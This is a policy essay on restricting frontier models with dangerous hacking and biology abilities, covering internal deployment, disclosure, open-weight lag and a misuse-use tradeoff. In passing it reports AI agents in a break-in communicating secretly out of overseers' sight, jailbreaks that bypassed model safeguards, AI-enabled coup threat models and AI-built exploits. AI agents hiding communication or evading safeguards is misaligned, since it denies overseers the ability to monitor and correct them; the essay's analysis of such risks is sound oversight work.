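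Neither company had sold access to these models, but both still had dangerous information to protect. They restricted access to the findings, withheld their methods and did not publish the exact dates of the discoveries. They are also adding safeguards to both their internal and commercial models to stop them from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. The companies evidently no longer think that being an employee is enough to let someone use a model for this kind of work.

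A mathematical finding is much harder to contain than a model. Twenty pages of plain text take up about 60 kilobytes, so a limit of 1 gigabyte a day would let more than 16,000 such documents through. Someone who understands the method could also remember it. The developer therefore has to decide who may see each dangerous result, as well as who may use the model that produced it.

Secrecy alone wouldn't have protected the public either, because people can replace vulnerable cryptography only if they know they need to. But adversaries also learn from a warning that there is something to find. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They urged everyone to move to the newer standards, and brought their own move forward to the first half of 2027.

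*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how the warnings began with a week of seemingly mixed messages from government and industry. On 2 December the NSA called for encryption upgrades to be sped up immediately, and on the same day it joined a statement that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Even security experts struggled to judge how serious the problem was, and cryptocurrency prices plunged. Outsiders could not examine the findings, so they had to interpret the wording of official statements.

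Defenders gained time because the companies looked for these weaknesses before releasing the models. But two companies found weaknesses independently, so others with similar models may find them too.

### What customers and the public lose

The most obvious cost to the developer is revenue. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing public offerings that could set records, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). A company trying to convince investors that it is growing fast will find it hard to keep its best product off the market.

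Stix and colleagues expected this incentive to weaken. They argued in April 2025 that automating AI research could become worth far more than selling access, and that a leading company might hide its best models so competitors could not learn from them. They noted that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, and kept Voice Engine, a speech-generation model, in-house for over a year.

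The main releases of 2026 don't fit this prediction well. OpenAI and Google chose to sell limited versions of Astra and Argon rather than sell nothing. The prediction may still come true if automated research becomes valuable enough, but for now a developer that kept its strongest model entirely to itself would give up a lot of money.

Customers would lose the model's help with ordinary work, most of which has nothing to do with weapons or hacking. The developer could make up for some of this by sharing results. For example, it could scan important software and send the maintainers fixes, much as Claude Security does for Anthropic's business customers. But the developer's staff would have to choose which software to scan, and they would miss problems that only its users know about.

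Internal-only deployment would also reduce outside testing. Kwon and Casper observe that public release produces a steady supply of user reports, independent research and press coverage. The jailbreak that led to Fable's suspension came from researchers at Amazon. With an internal model, outsiders learn only what the company chooses to tell them. The company may also know less about the model. Stix and colleagues worry that a model will get too little formal testing, and that staff will then discover its dangerous abilities while using it in their daily work.

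Some of this testing doesn't require a public release. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, began attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch. But a few invited specialists working for a limited time can't find the variety of problems that millions of users run into.

### Power in the hands of those with access

If one company has a model far better than anyone else's and shares it with nobody, it may use the model to increase its lead. Stix and colleagues give a simple example. Suppose AI algorithms normally become three times as efficient every year, and an internal model raises this to nine times. The time *t*, in years, that the company needs for a normal year's progress is the solution of

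9ᵗ = 3,

which is half a year. After two years its algorithms would be 81 times as efficient as at the start, while those of a competitor without such a model would be 9 times as efficient.

These gains would come from better software, so the company might not need to build the huge new data centres that usually alert outsiders to rapid progress. Governments could then find out very late that a private company had gained abilities they lacked, for instance in hacking or intelligence analysis.

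In the worst case Stix and colleagues consider, an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to the company's best model and use it against an elected government. A traditional coup needs many people to cooperate, and any of them may refuse or reveal the plan. AI systems could do much of their work instead. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make a similar argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which lists exclusive access to powerful AI as one of three main risk factors, along with AI systems loyal to a single leader and systems with secret loyalties that are hard to detect.

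This danger depends on AI that outperforms the best human experts at tasks such as persuasion and military planning. It also requires the group to have a large lead over everyone else, because a government with a comparable model could use it to defend itself. Restricting the best models to their developers makes such a lead more likely.

Public access gives only partial protection, though. Versions sold to the public have their hacking abilities blocked, but the developer's staff may use the same model without the blocks, which gives them an advantage over the public. Giving full access to several independent organisations, including some in government, would do more to reduce this advantage than selling a restricted version to everyone.

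### Outside auditors and reports to government

Stix and colleagues recommend safeguards for internal deployment rather than concluding that it is unacceptable. They say companies should give each employee only the access the job requires, test a model for deceptive behaviour before staff use it, and set up a board to oversee internal deployment. Companies should also describe each new model to cleared staff and the relevant government agencies before deploying it. In return, the government could offer help with security and energy.

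An internal board could catch careless decisions, but it is a weak defence against the executives who appoint it. Somebody outside the company also needs reliable information.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) sorts information about internal deployments into four categories: what a model can do, how the company uses it, what safety measures apply and who makes the decisions. Some of this information could help competitors or spies, so a company might publish a general account and give regulators the details in private.

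The value of a company's reports depends on its honesty. California's SB 53 requires regular summaries of the risks from internal use, but Kwon and Casper point out that neither it nor New York's similar RAISE Act provides for independent verification. Internal models can also change from week to week as staff retrain them and connect them to new tools, so a quarterly summary may be out of date.

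Outside investigators can check what a company reports. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI gave two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, about 1,300 records of what its agents had done, including their unedited reasoning. The investigators used these records to correct a common account of the agents' motives, which outsiders could not have done without them. But OpenAI chose the period they could examine, 7 to 13 July (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). The company's own account traces the agents' secret communication back to May.

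Kwon and Casper contrast this with American nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site and can see monitoring data as it comes in. Similar inspectors could work inside an isolated network without opening a connection to the outside. A foreign intelligence service could try to recruit them, so they would need the same vetting and supervision as the staff. They would also have to be free to report a problem without the company's permission, even though their reports might contain secrets.

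Reporting to the government helps prevent abuse of the model by the company, but not by the government itself. The officials who receive the reports may want the model's abilities for themselves, and the Pentagon had already penalised Anthropic for refusing to let it use Claude for surveillance. Also sending the reports to a legislative committee and an independent regulator would make it harder for a few officials and executives to keep a dangerous capability to themselves.

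## How long a restriction keeps a capability scarce

If one company restricts a model and a rival gives away an equally capable one a week later, the restriction has kept the capability scarce for only a week. All four ways of controlling access have this weakness, because their value depends partly on what other developers do.

How the rival releases its model also matters. If OpenAI or Google sells an equal of Mythos behind its own classifiers, an attacker still has to get past them. With an open-weight release, as with stolen weights, users can remove the safeguards, and copies stay in circulation even if the developer withdraws the original (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*). A restriction therefore loses most of its value once an open-weight model reaches the same ability.

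### The overall lag

Most estimates of the lag measure the time between an open-weight model and the first closed model that scored as high. Raschka (2026) used this method in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* and found on 3 December that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. On that index, open-weight models had trailed state-of-the-art closed models by an average of four months since January, according to Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*. The gap was about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an October 2025 estimate of around three months.

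These figures may understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. The forum analysis *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on tests whose questions are public, but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can train a model towards a public test, sometimes by accident. They can't prepare it in the same way for a particular company's network, so the longer lag may be the better guide to real attacks.

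A lag of three months also doesn't mean that open models will match the best closed model in three months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from June. Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a general index, level with a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but Fable 5 had already reached 60. Fable's lead would last until somebody got from 51 to 60. After a sudden jump by a closed model, that could take much longer than the usual lag.

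### The lag in hacking

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the tests behind its July estimate of four to seven months in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest hacking abilities of any open-weight model at its release, but was significantly less capable than the best closed American models.

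AISI then had the models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests and the simulated network had no active defenders. It also warned that the results did not show whether open-weight models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

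Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, was an early test of that. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put it level with the closed models of six to seven months earlier on Epoch AI's hacking index. Zhipu released the weights in August, so on this measure GLM-5.3 matched closed models from January or February and had not caught up with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced later.

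### GLM-5.3 on the tasks that made Mythos Preview notable

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview mainly because it could turn flaws into working attacks by itself. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested GLM-5.3 for Anthropic and concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that it could do this too. *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes the two models as close. Simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. In June, Anthropic expected other companies to need 6 to 12 months to produce such models, but GLM-5.3 arrived in under three months.

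Anthropic has a commercial reason to warn people about a free competitor. Zhipu's own figures, as reported by the news digest Tabbit, are more mixed. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% at reproducing known flaws, slightly above Mythos 5's 83.8%. On ExploitBench, which measures progress towards a working exploit, it scored 54.4% against 78% for Mythos 5. Zhipu had trained the model to find flaws and was surprised by how fast the model also got better at exploiting them.

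Opus 4.8, Fable 5's original fallback model, had scored 78.1% and 40% on the same two tests. If Zhipu's figures are comparable with Anthropic's, by the end of August anyone could download a better hacking model than Opus 4.8. Fable's block then denied an attacker able to run GLM-5.3 only the hacking ability that Mythos had beyond GLM-5.3.

Exploit writing had improved very quickly. The most serious result in ExploitBench is for a model to run code of its choice on the target. In July, American and British government testers found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 could not do this in any of the 41 tasks. The best closed models did so in 20 on average, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

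Long attacks were still difficult for open-weight models. The security firm Irregular gave GLM-5.3 13 multi-stage scenarios, and it completed three at least once. That was the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model, but leading closed models did better (AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). Restricting Mythos Preview seems to have kept its ability to write exploits scarce for about five months, and its ability to run whole attacks scarce for longer.

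### Lambert's objections

Nathan Lambert, writing on Interconnects in the week of the Mythos Preview announcement, objected to the alarm about a future open-weight equivalent. He argued that people were treating the gap between closed and open-weight models as fixed, when he expected open-weight models to fall further behind in general ability. He also said people were using one specific danger to argue against open-weight models in general.

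Lambert also thought people were paying too much attention to the weights and too little to the cost of running them. He guessed that a model of Mythos's size would need about 100 high-end Nvidia chips and cost $10,000 a day to run, which most people who could download it couldn't afford.

Lambert forecast on Interconnects that there would be no open-weight Mythos in 2026. He allowed that the gap between open-weight and closed models could narrow in hacking, because a developer can teach a model a lot about programming from public code. That gap did fall below the 6 to 10 months that AISI measured in 2025, and by October Lambert thought GLM-5.3 had reached Mythos's level.

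Computing costs were a weak barrier. AISI estimated that one full attempt at its simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 for the closed models it matched. An attacker can rent the chips for the hours needed. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that models criminals can run in private could transform the whole criminal economy, because such models help with many tasks in an attack and no provider monitors their use.

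Lambert later addressed the size of the harm. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), he quotes his earlier claim that the world would have been "more or less fine" if the weights of Mythos had leaked in April. He thought there would have been more attacks, but that they would have looked like an acceleration of existing trends. A wave of critical flaws in widely used software followed, and people called it "Black October". At the end of the month, Lambert largely stood by his view but admitted he was nervous about it.

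Some evidence supports his position. In September, the security analyst Sanabria (2026) wrote in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* that he had seen no rise in attacks using zero-days, which are flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about. His best guess was that criminals still had plenty of old, unrepaired flaws to use. But GLM-5.3 had been available for only a few weeks by then, and criminals may take longer than that to change their methods.

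### What defenders did with the head start

Anthropic's count of more than 10,000 serious flaws did not cover repairs. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has one of the clearest public records of repairs. After getting access to Mythos Preview, it fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. The April total was about 14 times Mozilla's earlier monthly rate.

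*Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the results partly to Mozilla's improved methods for directing models and filtering their reports. Defenders had also gained a good deal from a publicly available model. In February, before Mozilla had Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox, more than all sources together had reported in any month of 2025. Mozilla rated 14 of them as high severity, according to Anthropic, and shipped fixes in Firefox 148.

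Mozilla wrote in *The zero-days are numbered* that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively". That may be true of a well-staffed browser maker that can update its users' software automatically, but the software developer jyn, in *a year to fix security*, thinks the hard part for the industry as a whole is getting fixes installed.

Even users who install updates promptly face some risk from published patches. Firefox's code is public, so an attacker can study a fix during the "patch gap", the time before Mozilla ships the update that contains it. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could build working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches. It also built 8 complete attacks from 21 patches to the core of Windows, even though its source code is secret.

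Attackers no longer need Mythos to build exploits from public security fixes. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 the fixes for six Firefox releases. For about $1,000 per release, it built attacks that could read the files of anyone who opened a malicious web page. Lambert points out that the attacker would still have to get people to visit the page.

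The head start let Mozilla remove hundreds of old flaws but didn't make Firefox safe from new ones. Defenders who find flaws faster also publish more fixes for attackers to study, so they have to shorten the patch gap as well.

### Weighing misuse against lost use

A restriction that stops attackers also stops some honest customers. Markus Anderljung and Julian Hazell called this the "misuse-use tradeoff" in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (2023). They argued for restricting a capability when the potential harm is high, other measures are insufficient, and the restriction can be targeted narrowly.

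A simple formula adds the effect of time:

Net value = (*h* − *c*) × min(*L*, *T*) + *D*

Here *h* is the harm the restriction avoids each month, and *c* is the benefit honest users lose each month. *L* is the number of months until an equal model is freely available, and *T* is the number of months the developer plans to keep the restriction. The restriction has an effect only for the shorter of these periods, min(*L*, *T*). *D* is the defenders' one-off gain from having the capability first.

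The formula assumes that *h* and *c* both end at *L*, because attackers and honest users can then switch to the free model. The table uses invented values of *h* = 10, *D* = 15 and *T* = 12.

| Monthly benefit lost | *L* = 3 months | *L* = 6 months | *L* = 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| *c* = 6 | 27 | 39 | 63 |
| *c* = 12 | 9 | 3 | −9 |

When the harm the restriction prevents each month exceeds the losses it causes, a longer lag makes it more valuable. When *c* is 12, the restriction has a net loss of 2 units a month, which uses up the defenders' gain after seven and a half months. In that case, the developer should lift the restriction as soon as defenders have finished. If they need three months, setting *T* to 3 gives a net value of 9 units even when the lag is 12 months.

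In practice, defenders gain *D* gradually. If they finish only a third of the repairs in three months, *D* is 5 and the bottom left figure falls from 9 to −1. The assumption about *c* is also too simple, because honest customers may be able to buy a similar model with safeguards from another company well before *L*. That lowers the cost of the restriction without ending its protection. And if Lambert is right about the size of the harm, *h* may be lower than the developer thinks.

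### The four options for hacking and biology

For hacking, *D* can be large because a repaired flaw stays repaired. Defenders get no such quick gain in biology, so suppose *D* is zero and the other numbers stay the same. With *c* at 6, the restriction is worth 12 units if the lag is 3 months and 48 if it is 12 months. With *c* at 12, it is worth −6 and −24 units for the same lags. A restriction on biology is therefore worthwhile only if it prevents more than *c* units of harm each month.

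| Option | Hacking | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Public version with blocks | Low *c* for most customers, but little *D* unless defenders get fuller access | Low *c* if the blocks are narrow, since few customers need the blocked answers |
| Vetted access | The largest *D*, if members repair flaws quickly and keep their accounts secure | Little *D*, but a lower *c* because approved scientists can keep working |
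| Government control | *D* only if officials admit defenders quickly, and a high *c* if they shut the model down for everyone | Worth a higher *c* if it delays similar models from other developers |
| Internal-only use | High *c*, and *D* only from flaws the developer's own staff find and report | The largest *h*, but also the largest *c*, because outside researchers lose access |

For hacking, the best approach is probably to block the capability in the public version, give vetted users access to it, and loosen the blocks as defenders finish their repairs and open-weight models catch up. Lawfare goes further and argues that trying to keep dangerous models from bad actors will fail, so governments should concentrate on making computer systems more secure. The short lag before open-weight models catch up supports that advice, but giving defenders priority for a few months still has some value.

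For biology, the blocked public version with exemptions for vetted scientists looks best, because it keeps *c* low for as long as the block is needed. The same average harm can also be more serious in biology than in hacking. A 0.1% monthly chance of an epidemic that does 10,000 units of damage means an expected 10 units of damage a month, the same as a steady stream of hacks that does 10 units a month. But society can learn from the first hacks and adjust, whereas the first epidemic may be the disaster the restriction was supposed to prevent.

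Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* treats this difference as less of a concern. It argues that AI will make biological attacks slightly more effective before it makes them vastly more effective, and that governments will ban open-weight models after the first small attack. It acknowledges that such attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there might be no small attack to serve as a warning. This possibility is a serious weakness in a plan for dealing with epidemics, especially since nobody can recall weights already downloaded.

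None of these lag estimates covers biology specifically, and AISI warns against extending its hacking results to other subjects. A single developer can choose *T* but has little influence over *L*. Governments have somewhat more influence, for instance through the November rule on remote use of chips. Developers of open-weight models could lengthen *L* by filtering dangerous biology out of their training data. Casper and colleagues think filtering can work for whole scientific fields, but consider it an open question whether it can work for hacking.
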